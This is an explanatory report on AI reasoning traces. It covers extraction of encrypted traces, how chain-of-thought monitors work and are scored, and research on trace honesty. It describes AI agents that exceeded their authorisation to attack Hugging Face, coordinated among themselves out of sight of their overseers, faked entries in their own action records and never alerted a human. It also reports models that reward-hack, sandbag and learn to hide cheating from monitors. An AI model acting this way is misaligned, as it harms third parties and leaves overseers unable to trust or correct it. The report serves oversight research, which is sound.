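The only outside check so far is narrow. After Panfilov and colleagues reported the flaw, they could no longer carry out the same attacks on any of the three providers. This confirms that the providers blocked those attacks, but it doesn't show that new ones would fail.

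Anthropic says its screening blocks fewer than one legitimate request in a thousand. 日本時事新聞 notes that OpenAI gave no such figure. The figure matters for judging the security results because a filter can reach a very low attack rate just by blocking many requests.

The published figures measure extraction, but providers worry more about distillation. A competitor that can no longer get real traces can still buy answers and summaries and rebuild the reasoning from them. To find out how much the repairs protect a provider's competitive position, researchers would have to compare student models trained on what attackers could collect before the repairs with models trained on what they could collect afterward.

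### What failed and what held

The encryption held, but the rules about where a block could be used failed, and the providers had kept those rules undocumented. Kerckhoffs's principle would have suited this case, because a cryptographer reviewing a published design would probably have asked early on whether each block was tied to an account and a conversation. Green found the problem in a weekend without any documentation. He also judged in Cryptography Engineering that the changing number N in Anthropic's blocks was probably a little too short, the kind of comment that public review produces with little effort.

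Secrecy about the design explains only part of the delay. The providers had Green's report in May, but apparently did not regard replay as a security problem until others showed what it made possible. Publication gave the providers the information they needed, but may also have given it to the people behind the July campaign. The providers could have acted much sooner, because the rules for blocks run on their own servers.

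The repairs show that a provider can protect customers from one another. Once a block carries its owner's account number, a stranger who copies it will fail the tag check, however he words his request. Before then, strangers could read data about customers that the customers themselves could not, an arrangement that Panfilov and colleagues say "provides neither privacy nor security".

Protecting a trace from the customer whose request produced it is harder. The model has to read the trace to continue from it, so there is always some chance that it will repeat the contents. Panfilov and colleagues therefore call encrypted traces "semi-hidden" at best. Storing the trace on the provider's servers would not remove this risk. Deleting it after each answer would protect earlier reasoning, but the model could no longer use that reasoning. While the model is still writing a trace, the provider has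 to rely on training and filters, which sometimes fail.

A success rate of 0.9 percent seriously hinders a competitor that needs thousands of traces, but it is much less of an obstacle for someone who wants a single harmful detail. If each attempt had an independent 0.9 percent chance of success, at least one of a hundred attempts would succeed about 60 percent of the time, unless the provider closed the account first.

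## What can overseers learn from a raw trace?

A raw trace may reveal why a model took the actions recorded in its log. In OpenAI's tests, monitors that read traces detected misbehaviour far better than monitors that saw only the results. In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Their traces gave outside investigators evidence about motives that were unclear from the actions alone. This kind of oversight works only if models write down the relevant considerations, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra does so less often than its predecessor.

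### How monitors read traces

A large provider's models write far more text than people could read, so the usual monitor is another language model. It receives a record of the first model's work and a question, such as whether that model cheated, and returns a verdict. OpenAI's system ranks the problems it detects by urgency and pages the security team for the most urgent.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, compares three kinds of monitor, all of which receive the task. An action-only monitor also receives the model's answers and tool use, a trace-only monitor receives the reasoning, and a full-context monitor receives everything.

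OpenAI's tests indicate that a monitor would notice many highly destructive actions without reading the model's reasoning. The trace is most useful when the same action could be innocent or deliberate. For example, a model that does badly on a test of dangerous abilities may lack those abilities or may be holding back, and its wrong answers could look the same in both cases.

In a more common example, a model has to repair a program until it passes a set of tests, and it adds a table of ready-made results that covers every test. A monitor that sees only the code may take the table for a sensible way to save time. If the model writes in its trace that the real repair is too hard and the table will satisfy the tests, a monitor that also reads the trace can recognise the table as cheating.

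### Detection and false alarms

Suppose the model attempts 1,000 such repairs and cheats on 50 of them. The table compares two monitors, using invented numbers.

| What the monitor sees | Cheating runs caught, of 50 | Honest runs flagged, of 950 | Detection rate (%) | False-alarm rate (%) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 20 | 95 | 40 | 10 | 0.36 |
| Actions and trace | 40 | 38 | 80 | 4 | 0.77 |

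The score in the last column is a common measure of monitorability called g-mean², which *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) defines as the detection rate multiplied by the share of honest runs that the monitor leaves alone:

g-mean² = detection rate × (1 − false-alarm rate)

The second monitor scores 0.80 × 0.96, or about 0.77. A monitor that flagged everything would catch every cheat but score zero, because the two rates are multiplied. A monitor that never flagged anything would also score zero, and flagging by coin toss would score 0.25.

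In this example, the trace also makes the alerts more trustworthy. Only 20 of the first monitor's 115 alerts are correct, compared with 40 of the second monitor's 78. But serious misconduct is usually much rarer than one run in twenty. When OpenAI simulated 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with Astra, its monitor flagged 0.063 percent for serious misconduct. If misconduct were that rare, even the second monitor would raise about 80 alerts for every case it caught. The score does not account for how rare misconduct is, so a monitor can score well and still send its human reviewers mostly false alarms.

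### How researchers test monitorability

To calculate these rates, researchers need to know what the model really did. In December 2025 OpenAI introduced 13 evaluations in 24 test environments, developed by Guan and colleagues. The evaluations use three methods to establish what the model did.

- An intervention test changes something, such as adding a hint to a question, and checks whether the monitor can tell that the change influenced the answer.
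- A process test uses a problem with few possible solution methods, such as a proof that requires certain theorems, and checks whether the monitor can identify the steps the model took.
- An outcome-property test measures something about the result, such as whether a program cheats, and checks whether the monitor can predict it.

Intervention tests have a complication, because a model might have chosen the hinted answer anyway. Suppose it picks option B in 20 of 100 attempts without a hint and in 60 of 100 with a hint that points to B. The hint then caused at least 40 of the 60 B answers, or two-thirds. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses a score that takes this into account:

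monitorability score = share of B answers that the monitor attributes to the hint ÷ minimum share that the hint caused, up to a maximum of 1

If the monitor attributes 30 of the 60 answers to the hint, the score is 0.50 ÷ 0.67, or 0.75. If it attributes all 60, it gets the maximum score of 1, even though the model might have given 20 of those answers without the hint. False alarms therefore need a separate measure.

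*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) describes a more basic limit. Researchers can estimate how many answers a hint caused, but they generally cannot identify which ones. A hint caused an answer only if the model would not have given that answer without it, and nobody can observe the same run with and without the hint.

In OpenAI's evaluations, monitors that could read the trace did substantially better than those that saw only actions. Longer traces were generally easier to monitor. OpenAI concluded in 2025 that monitoring a model's reasoning is "far more effective than monitoring outputs alone".

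### What the Hugging Face traces revealed

The July attack shows what traces can add in a real investigation. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit a specified flaw in a program. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages through a shared software store. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

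Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed these events in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for the research group Redwood Research. They examined more than 70,000 messages and files, along with about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and raw traces.

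The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. They had worked out within hours how to produce the answers, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained in the wrong way. Because they had broken into a site that hosts datasets and copied private ones, they seemed to be looking for the answers themselves. OpenAI initially gave that explanation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

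The investigators had an AI model classify the reasons in the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. It found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. The model judged the main motive to be understanding the scorer for about 60 percent of the agents and finding solutions or records for about 30 percent. The agents feared a scorer check that OpenAI was not running. Without evidence of this mistaken belief, it would be hard to explain why agents that already had the answers attacked another company.

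The traces also show that many agents knew the attack was outside their task. One wrote that "the user only authorizes target server", and another justified continuing by writing "task impossible, peers doing it". A third recognised the activity as malicious and did not take part. A log of actions would show that the third agent did not attack, but not that it had considered the attack and rejected it.

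Although this evidence rules out an innocent misunderstanding for those agents, clearer instructions can still help. The UK AI Security Institute later tested Astra in simulated hacking tasks where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. In a group of runs that were especially likely to go wrong, every trace discussed what the task allowed. Overseers can use traces to help diagnose a problem, but they still need experiments to find a remedy.

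Much of the agents' coordination was visible in their messages, where they assigned work, shared files and announced plans. The traces also show why agents went along with it. Some risked ending their own attempts so that others would learn how the system responded. Such an experiment could look like an ordinary crash in a log of actions, but the trace of one agent with much of its computing budget left shows that it weighed the loss against the benefit to the group and concluded "Sacrifice rational". The investigators also found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none tried.

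Some agents also faked entries in the record of their own actions, in about 7 percent of the transcripts. Whenever agents gave a reason for this in their traces, it was to fool the automatic scorer. From the actions alone, the tampering would look like an attempt to hide from human investigators. The traces also helped expose the fakes. In one case the record showed an ordinary command, but the agent wrote in its trace that a trial of the faking method had worked. All the fakes the investigators found were small tests, and a search for agents trying to manipulate their traces found none.

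The investigators could not read so much text, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis. About 5 percent of the attacking agents were copies of the same model. The model's first search for deception missed the faked entries, and one of its reports did not make clear that an agent's action had been malicious. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the classification of motives closely, so the figure of 97 out of 100 depends on GPT-5.6 Sol's interpretation of what the agents wrote about themselves.

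The traces also did not prevent the attack. A trace can help only if a monitor reads it in time. An outage on 4 July, caused by agents' earlier use of the software store, led OpenAI to start a security investigation. OpenAI cleared the store and restarted its experiments on 7 July, and the agents set up new message boards the next day. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the safeguards it uses for public products would have detected the attack. The company has since begun to examine its agents' traces much more closely, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

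### When a trace leaves out the reason

The Hugging Face traces contain the agents' own accounts of their motives, and earlier research showed that such accounts can be incomplete. In Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in only 25 percent of its traces on average, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent. A monitor that trusted the other traces would have believed the model had worked out the answer by itself.

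Other researchers replied that these questions were too easy to be a fair test. A model can follow a hint without mentioning it, but it cannot do a long calculation without writing down intermediate results. Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that monitoring should therefore be more reliable on tasks where the model needs its trace. This shifted attention from whether a trace is complete to whether it contains what a monitor needs.

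*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) challenges that reassurance. Since a trace cannot include every detail of a model's computation, the paper's standard is only that a monitor be able to identify the key factors behind the answer. It reports failures to meet this standard even in cases where the model needed its trace to reach the answer. The trace can contain the necessary calculation and still omit something that influenced the result.

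The Hugging Face traces are probably better evidence of the agents' plans than of their motives. An attack that takes days and many steps is difficult to plan without writing the plan down, but a motive takes much less computation, so a model could act on one without ever mentioning it. The evidence that agents knew they were breaking the rules is also fairly strong, because they wrote it down against their own interest. The absence of a motive from the traces is weaker evidence that no agent had it.

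A trace may also fail to reveal that a model is underperforming on purpose. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly in evaluations, the model could evade even monitors designed to detect this. The test does not show how often Astra would underperform without being told to.

Based on its results with Astra, OpenAI argues that overseers also need methods that do not rely on the trace. One method it is investigating is monitoring the model's internal activity while the model works.

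### Why Astra's traces reveal less

When OpenAI released Astra in September, it warned that the model was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. It ran the 2025 evaluations on both models, using Sol as the monitor. Astra scored lower than Sol at most trace lengths when the monitor saw only the trace, and at most output lengths when it saw the full context.

Most of the gap arose because Astra writes shorter traces, including more that are empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compared traces of similar length, the gap largely closed in several environments but remained in others. In a test with medical questions, for example, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its trace appeared independent of that opinion. In impossible coding tasks, Astra tended to describe a way of cheating as normal program design, while Sol more often wrote openly that it was getting around a rule.

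Astra scored higher than Sol with action-only monitors, partly because its answers more often acknowledged what had influenced them. Less encouragingly, in one environment it scored higher simply because it hid a violation more clumsily than Sol did.

OpenAI also found that Astra can do much more without a reasoning trace. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the tasks it can complete this way may have become about ten times longer, measured by the time a person would need. When told to conceal misconduct, Astra sometimes evaded monitors that could read its trace, apparently mainly on tasks it could complete without written reasoning.

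A day before the model's release, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* (2026) offered a possible explanation. According to Tech Brew's summary of the report, Astra uses "recurrent depth", meaning it repeatedly loops its internal calculations back through itself. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) explains that an ordinary language model passes each token through a fixed series of layers. This limits how much it can calculate before it writes the next token, so it has to write out intermediate results when a problem is hard. A model that loops through its layers can calculate for longer between tokens, so it has less need to write these results out. Tech Brew quotes Greenblatt's fear that this could be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

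OpenAI said it was "quite confident" that Astra's architecture did not explain one of the changes, the model's greater control over its trace. That leaves open whether the architecture helps Astra work without a trace. The two abilities may be connected, since OpenAI found that they rose together. An outsider could test whether the architecture plays a role by comparing two models that differ only in whether they loop, but OpenAI has not published such a comparison.

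### Can a model control what it writes?

A trace is more trustworthy if the model has little ability to shape it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, published in March 2026, measured this ability by giving models instructions about how to write their traces, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. The test has more than 13,000 tasks, each pairing an ordinary problem with one instruction.

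None of the 13 models could reliably control their reasoning traces as instructed. Their traces followed the instructions in 0.1 to 15.4 percent of cases, and the models often noted in the trace that they were failing but kept failing. Telling a model that a monitor was watching raised its success only slightly. In one small open model, reinforcement learning reduced this control more than tenfold, which suggested that further training might keep models from misrepresenting their reasoning in traces.

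Six months later, Astra did not fit this pattern. The September results cover traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens because longer traces are harder to control.

| Model | Traces that followed the instruction (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9 |

Astra's control over its trace also increased during reinforcement learning. In one example, OpenAI asked it a history question and told it to think about something else in its trace. Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and then gave the correct answer. The example shows that a readable, fluent trace can be useless to a monitor, but the question needed little reasoning, so it does not show that Astra could do the same with a hard problem.

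OpenAI does not know why control increased. It is "fairly confident" that it did not significantly reward or penalise what Astra wrote in its traces. The next section examines the effects of that kind of training. The March test also measures obedience to a user, whereas the concern in monitoring is that a model might shape its trace for its own reasons.

*The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared control and monitorability in 12 models and found that the relationship between them depended on the instruction and the evaluation. A rise in control is a warning sign, but it cannot replace a direct test of whether monitors still work.

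The same ability can help protect privacy. Puerto and colleagues trained models to follow instructions about their traces so that the models would keep private data out of them. But a model that can leave out a patient's diagnosis on request may also be better able to leave out evidence of its own misconduct. Developers who want both privacy and oversight may do better to protect private data without training the model to censor its reasoning.

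### What outside readers add

OpenAI now runs its own monitors on all of Astra's work with tools, including work for customers. The case for also letting outsiders read traces depends on what they would add to that monitoring.

OpenAI first gave Wijk and colleagues about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test whether the set was complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could find the agents behind only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger scale, estimated that the transcripts covered about 30 percent of the activity, and supplied almost 1,200 more, some of which overlapped with the first set. The investigators learned only then that agents had succeeded in faking entries in the record.

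Outside readers can also use a raw trace to judge how much a good test result is worth. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 41.1 percent of Astra's samples at a high reasoning setting, its reasoning mentioned that it was in a test. Apollo therefore concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about how Astra would behave elsewhere. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, notes that the true rate of awareness may be higher, because Astra writes down less of its thinking.

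Apollo could compare that rate only with GPT-5.5's, which was 27.7 percent, because it had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's traces. Outsiders with no access at all must rely on what the company publishes. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, had to estimate one rate in its argument from a chart because OpenAI had not reported it.

Independent readers would be especially useful for checking OpenAI's claim that Astra is better behaved than Sol. In the simulation of employees' coding tasks, the company's monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs for serious misconduct and 73 of Sol's. Astra may have behaved better, or its shorter traces may have contained less evidence for the monitor to detect. We can't tell which from the number of flags alone, and OpenAI acknowledges that monitoring has limits. A reader with both models' transcripts could examine a random sample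 of each model's unflagged runs and estimate how much misconduct the monitor had missed.

Outside readers of a trace may still depend on the developer. In a LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, critics objected that OpenAI had chosen the questions and could remove material from the report. They also objected to using a model involved in the attack to analyse that attack. OpenAI allowed the investigators to publish only thirty verbatim passages from the raw traces, so other researchers cannot check most of their interpretations. The terms of evaluators' access, covered in a later section, partly determine how much their conclusions can be trusted.

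Reports to regulators could provide another check. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) notes that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, co-wrote a 2025 paper asking developers to measure and report monitorability. The European Union's code of practice for AI companies calls for them to report this to the EU's AI Office. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes Pachocki as now saying that the ability to rely on trace monitoring is "progressively diminishing". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has urged him to lead work on an industry standard with precise technical specifications. Such a standard would let regulators compare models from different companies, but someone with access to the traces would still have to confirm the reported scores.

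Adding readers also takes more computing power. The analysis of the Hugging Face transcripts used about $400,000 worth of services in six days, which OpenAI provided for free. A model from another developer could have read the transcripts without GPT-5.6 Sol's conflict of interest, but OpenAI would have had to give that model access to the raw traces that the company hides from competitors.

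## Does showing traces to the public make them less honest?

Publishing traces could make them less honest if developers responded by training their models to write traces that look acceptable. Experiments show that such training can teach a model to misbehave without writing down its plans. There is much less evidence that publication would lead developers to train models this way. Hiding traces from the public has not reliably kept them out of training, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both accidentally exposed traces to their reward systems.

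The safety argument for hiding traces needs all three steps in the table to hold.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A public trace embarrasses the developer or upsets users | Likely in some cases, because raw traces can contain objectionable text, though DeepSeek's public traces were popular |
| The developer trains the model to write more acceptable traces | Assumed |
| The model stops writing down bad intentions but still acts on them | Shown in experiments |

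### What happened when OpenAI penalised "bad thoughts"

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports the founding experiment, by Bowen Baker and colleagues. They trained a model of the same class as o1 and o3-mini to work on partly written programs until all the tests passed. The model alternated between writing its trace and taking actions, such as opening or editing a file. It could earn its reward by finishing the program or by tampering with the tests. Tampering is a form of reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend.

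Two versions of GPT-4o served as monitors, one that saw only the model's actions and one that also read its trace. In a chart of the training run, the version that read the trace caught nearly all the cheating that the action-only version caught, as well as cheating that the action-only version missed. The model often stated its plans openly, with remarks such as "Let's hack". During training it found two ways to cheat on almost every task, and the researchers fixed each flaw after noticing it.

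The researchers then tested whether the monitor could prevent cheating as well as detect it. During training, they lowered the model's reward whenever the monitor flagged its trace. The penalised model cheated less than a model trained without the penalty and completed more tasks honestly, but the monitor missed almost all the cheating that remained. In one example, the model without the penalty wrote that it would skip all the tests, and did so. The penalised model wrote about possible faults in the program, then removed the check from a test so that the test would always pass.

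The table uses invented numbers to show why a penalty can have this effect. An honest repair succeeds three times in ten, cheating always passes the tests, and the penalty for a suspicious trace cancels the reward.

| What the model does | Average reward for the task | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts an honest repair | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Cheats and writes down the plan | 1 | −1 | 0 |
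| Cheats without writing down the plan | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A model that has always written down its plans does better by switching to honest repairs. But if it ever cheats without mentioning the plan, it gets the full reward, and training strengthens that behaviour. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, saw this sequence when they trained a small Qwen model on programming problems. The model cheated less for roughly the first 400 of 1,500 training steps, then resumed cheating, with traces that fooled the monitor.

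In the OpenAI penalty experiment, the monitor read only the trace. OpenAI notes that tampering as crude as removing a check was possible only because the monitor could not see the model's actions. Training can therefore make the trace useless as evidence, while other evidence of the cheating may remain. OpenAI advised developers not to apply strong training pressure to traces. It found that light pressure could make a model more capable and better behaved, but warned that developers would struggle to tell when the model had started to hide its intentions.

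### Training on answers can change traces too

A developer that never rewards or penalises a trace can still end up with a misleading one. Anwar and colleagues used three tasks with a flaw that the model could exploit:

- In the programming task, the model saw two tests and could write code that passed only those two. A third, hidden test showed whether the code really worked.
- In the mathematics task, the grader accepted any negative number as correct.
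- In the translation task, the model had to express theorems in Lean, a formal language for mathematics. The grader checked only the syntax, so a meaningless statement could pass.

Penalising suspicious traces made hiding worse on all three tasks. But on the mathematics and translation tasks, traces became misleading even when the researchers rewarded only the result. The model wrote what looked like real reasoning, including correct intermediate steps, and then gave an answer that exploited the flaw. Writing a negative number takes no planning, so the model could cheat without using its trace. The researchers had used the mathematics instructions to hint at the flaw and encourage cheating, so the results don't show how often this would happen in ordinary training.

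Training pressure on answers can also affect traces. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) describes two causes of this "feedback spillover". Suppose a company penalises answers that mention cheating. Traces that mention cheating tend to precede such answers, so training makes both less common. The same weights produce both the trace and the answer, so a habit learned for one can carry over to the other. The model may keep cheating but stop mentioning it. Research cited in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) found that hidden reasoning learned from output-only training also carried over to other tasks.

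Even a routine technical choice in training may affect whether traces are honest. At the UK AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom told models about flaws in a programming task and asked them not to exploit the flaws. In two training runs, the models learned to do so anyway. The traces matched what the model did in the run without a KL penalty, but not in the run with one. The penalty discourages a model from drifting far from its original behaviour, so it may have kept the traces sounding like the original model while the actions changed, but two runs cannot establish the cause.

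These results weaken the case for hiding traces from the public. If ordinary training on answers can make traces misleading, hiding them removes only one possible cause.

### Would publication lead developers to train their traces?

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues made the most influential statement of the concern in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025). The group includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute. They call the ability to monitor traces a new and fragile opportunity.

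The statement gives two reasons why a trace may reveal misbehaviour. A model may need to write its reasoning down to complete a hard task, or it may do so out of habit. Training to make traces look good threatens the habit most directly. The statement also warns that training on answers could put indirect pressure on traces, that more reinforcement learning could make them harder to read, and that new designs could let models reason without writing.

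Korbak and colleagues see arguments for and against publishing traces. Users who can read traces can report problems, but publication "could backfire" if developers start training traces to look safe in order to avoid legal trouble or damage to their reputation. This is a prediction, and they give no example of a developer that has reacted this way. They don't recommend for or against publication.

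The Frontier Model Forum's *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) leans more towards secrecy. The industry body advises developers to avoid training traces to "look nice" where possible, and it declines to recommend publishing traces, so that developers will not face outside pressure to sanitise them. Its position on publication also suits companies that hide traces for commercial reasons.

*Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* suggests that regulation, as well as customers' preferences, could lead developers to remove signs of harmful intent from traces. Even if traces were kept confidential, a regulator that punished companies for what their models wrote in them could have the same effect as an angry public.

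A possible real example comes from Anthropic's 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, which says that some early Claude models had incentives to keep harmful content out of their traces. Later models learned partly by imitating transcripts from earlier ones, so they may leave such content out too. Anthropic displayed the full traces of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025, but the report does not name the early models or say whether Anthropic created those incentives because people would read the traces.

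### Promises and mistakes

OpenAI said in 2024 that it would not train o1 to make its traces comply with its policies or please users. Anthropic says in its risk report that it does not train against any monitoring of traces, with two exceptions. It deliberately used filters that could read traces to help select some of the older transcripts that Mythos Preview learned to imitate, and a technical error let the programs that calculate rewards read the traces.

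Anthropic had made this kind of error before, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. OpenAI later disclosed a similar mistake, which Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines.

| Models | What went wrong | Share of training affected |
|---|---|---|
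| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic had not made clear whether it wanted to avoid training on traces | Not stated |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | A technical error exposed traces, mostly near the end of training | Under 0.01% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | A second error exposed traces in computer-use, office and some science tasks | About 8% of episodes for Mythos Preview |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking and other OpenAI models | Models that graded the work could read the traces | 1.5% of attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking |

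Anthropic does not know whether the error significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning, but considers some effect plausible. In a test that asks a model to complete a secret task alongside its official one, the success rate with long traces rose from about zero for earlier models to 3.8 percent for Mythos Preview. Many other things changed between those models, so the error may not have contributed to the increase.

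OpenAI investigated its own mistake more closely and found that giving the graders access to traces made no measurable difference to the rewards they awarded. OpenAI's monitorability score also stayed fairly constant during the affected training. The company then ran further experiments in which graders read traces, and found no substantial change in the properties it measured. Nearly all of these experiments had more affected samples than any of the released models.

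These checks could have missed a rare effect. In a hypothetical example from Redwood Research, a model mentions a wish for power in one of every thousand affected traces, and the grader marks down only those. If 1.5 percent of attempts were affected, the rate for GPT-5.4 Thinking, about 15 in every million would teach the model not to mention its goal. That would barely change an average score, but the model might still learn from it over a very large training run. Outsiders cannot calculate the risk because OpenAI treats the scale of its training as a commercial secret.

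Redwood Research still considers serious damage unlikely. It estimates about a 3 percent chance that the mistake taught the models to suppress concerning statements, and says OpenAI's evidence removed about 80 percent of the worry the disclosure had raised. It thinks habits inherited from older models and spillover from answers could easily matter more than the mistake.

The promises also leave room for some training on traces. In a method called deliberative alignment, OpenAI trains a model to imitate traces that recall and apply the company's safety rules. This is different from punishing a model for admitting that it plans to cheat, and it need not teach the model to hide anything. But it does shape the trace directly, so a company's statement that it "does not train on traces" means little unless the company says which kinds of training it rules out.

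### Can training make traces more informative?

A complete ban on training traces could also rule out useful repairs. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a trace for making the model's output easier to predict, without asking a monitor whether the trace looks good. For each question, the model writes several traces and outputs. Leaving out an adjustment for the length of the output, the score for a trace is:

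score = log p(output | its own trace) − log (average p(output | each trace for that question))

Suppose a model writes four traces for a programming problem and produces a cheating program after one of them. If that trace sets out the plan, the cheating program might have a probability of 0.8 after it, and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after the others. The average is 0.3, so the score is log(0.8/0.3), or about 0.98. If the trace gives no hint of the plan, the program is equally likely after all four traces and the score is zero. The reward is therefore higher for a trace that reveals what the model is about to do.

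A model could cheat this objective by learning a private code in which, for example, an innocent phrase stands for a plan to tamper with the tests. To discourage that, the researchers also limit how far the model's outputs can change after a given trace.

They tried the method on a small Qwen model that had learned to hide its cheating from a monitor. The last column is the g-mean² score from the previous section, calculated from the two rates.

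| Version of the model | Cheating detected (%) | False alarms (%) | g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|
| After learning to hide | 1.4 | 2.9 | 0.01 |
| Retrained with the limit on outputs | 37.4 | 3.9 | 0.36 |
| Retrained without the limit | 54.5 | 20.1 | 0.44 |

Longer traces do not explain the improvement. When the researchers rewarded length alone, the monitor detected only 3.9 percent of the cheating. The version without the limit had the best g-mean² score, but it raised five times as many false alarms as the version with the limit and solved far fewer problems. Even with the limit, the monitor missed more than three-fifths of the cheating, so preventing the damage is still better than trying to repair it.

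A larger model might also find ways to game the score. In their earlier paper, Anwar and colleagues told gpt-oss-120b that the evaluator rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable. The share of traces that repeated the answer at least twice rose from 3.8 to 55.1 percent. A model judging the traces found explicit attempts to exploit the score in only about 1 percent of them, but repeating an answer does little to clarify the reasoning for a monitor.

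### Are public traces more sanitised?

If publishing traces pushes developers to clean them up, models with public traces should write less candid ones than models with hidden traces. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind came closest to making that comparison in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025). They had access to Gemini's raw traces and compared them with those of three open models on difficult problems that each model had solved. Another model scored how readable each trace was and whether it contained all the reasoning a person would need to reach the answer.

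| Model | Can the public get the raw trace? | Readability (%) | Completeness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 99.8 | 99.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | 99.9 | 97.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Yes | 99.7 | 96.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 99.2 | 98.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | Yes | 97.3 | 95.3 |

Emmons and colleagues consider the differences mostly negligible. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge and got similar results with Gemini 2.5 Flash, also a Google model. Google didn't replace Gemini's raw thoughts with summaries until 2025, so it may have trained these models expecting customers to read their traces.

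The scores are also a poor test of honesty, since a trace can show a complete calculation and still leave out the model's motive. Anwar and colleagues used the same two measures on the models they had trained to avoid a monitor. Adding the monitor's penalty to training on the task roughly doubled the completeness score in programming, from 0.8 to 1.7 out of 4, and raised it from 2.1 to 3.3 in mathematics. Yet the monitor became worse at recognising cheating, even though almost all the traces were perfectly readable.

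It is therefore unknown whether public traces are more sanitised. Anthropic's tests with hints cannot settle the question, because the traces of both Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 were public. A better experiment would give the same hints to comparable models, some with public traces and some with hidden ones, and count how often each model's traces disclosed that it had used them. The researchers would also need to know how each developer had trained its model's traces, since differences in training could also affect how often the traces disclosed this.

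### Could summaries absorb the pressure?

A developer can satisfy the public without altering the raw trace. In 2025 OpenAI suggested leaving raw traces unrestricted and using a second model to summarise them or remove unacceptable text. If users complain, the developer can retrain the second model instead of the first, so overseers can still read the original trace.

This gives a developer a safety reason to show the public a summary instead of the raw trace, but no reason to withhold the raw trace from overseers who will keep it confidential. It also means that user complaints need not lead to sanitised traces, even if many people read some account of the model's reasoning.

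Overseers can still create pressure. An evaluator's report that quotes an embarrassing passage could damage a company as much as a user's screenshot could. A regulator could reduce this pressure by judging developers on their models' behaviour and their own responses to warnings in traces, without penalising them for the warnings themselves.

Pressure can even come from inside the company. Korbak and colleagues point out that developers who use traces to find and fix reward hacking may, over many training runs, favour models whose traces reveal less. Anthropic tries to limit this by keeping its main monitoring separate from developing fixes. When the monitoring finds a problem, staff recreate it in a simple test, develop the fix against that test, and train the model on different examples.

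### Checking the promise

Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to know whether a company has kept its promise not to train on traces. Redwood Research, which follows the subject closely, had heard that OpenAI staff were working hard to protect traces from training, and it praised OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" in a post on Anthropic's errors. OpenAI then found its own mistake after building a system to scan past training runs. The public learned of both companies' mistakes because the companies disclosed them.

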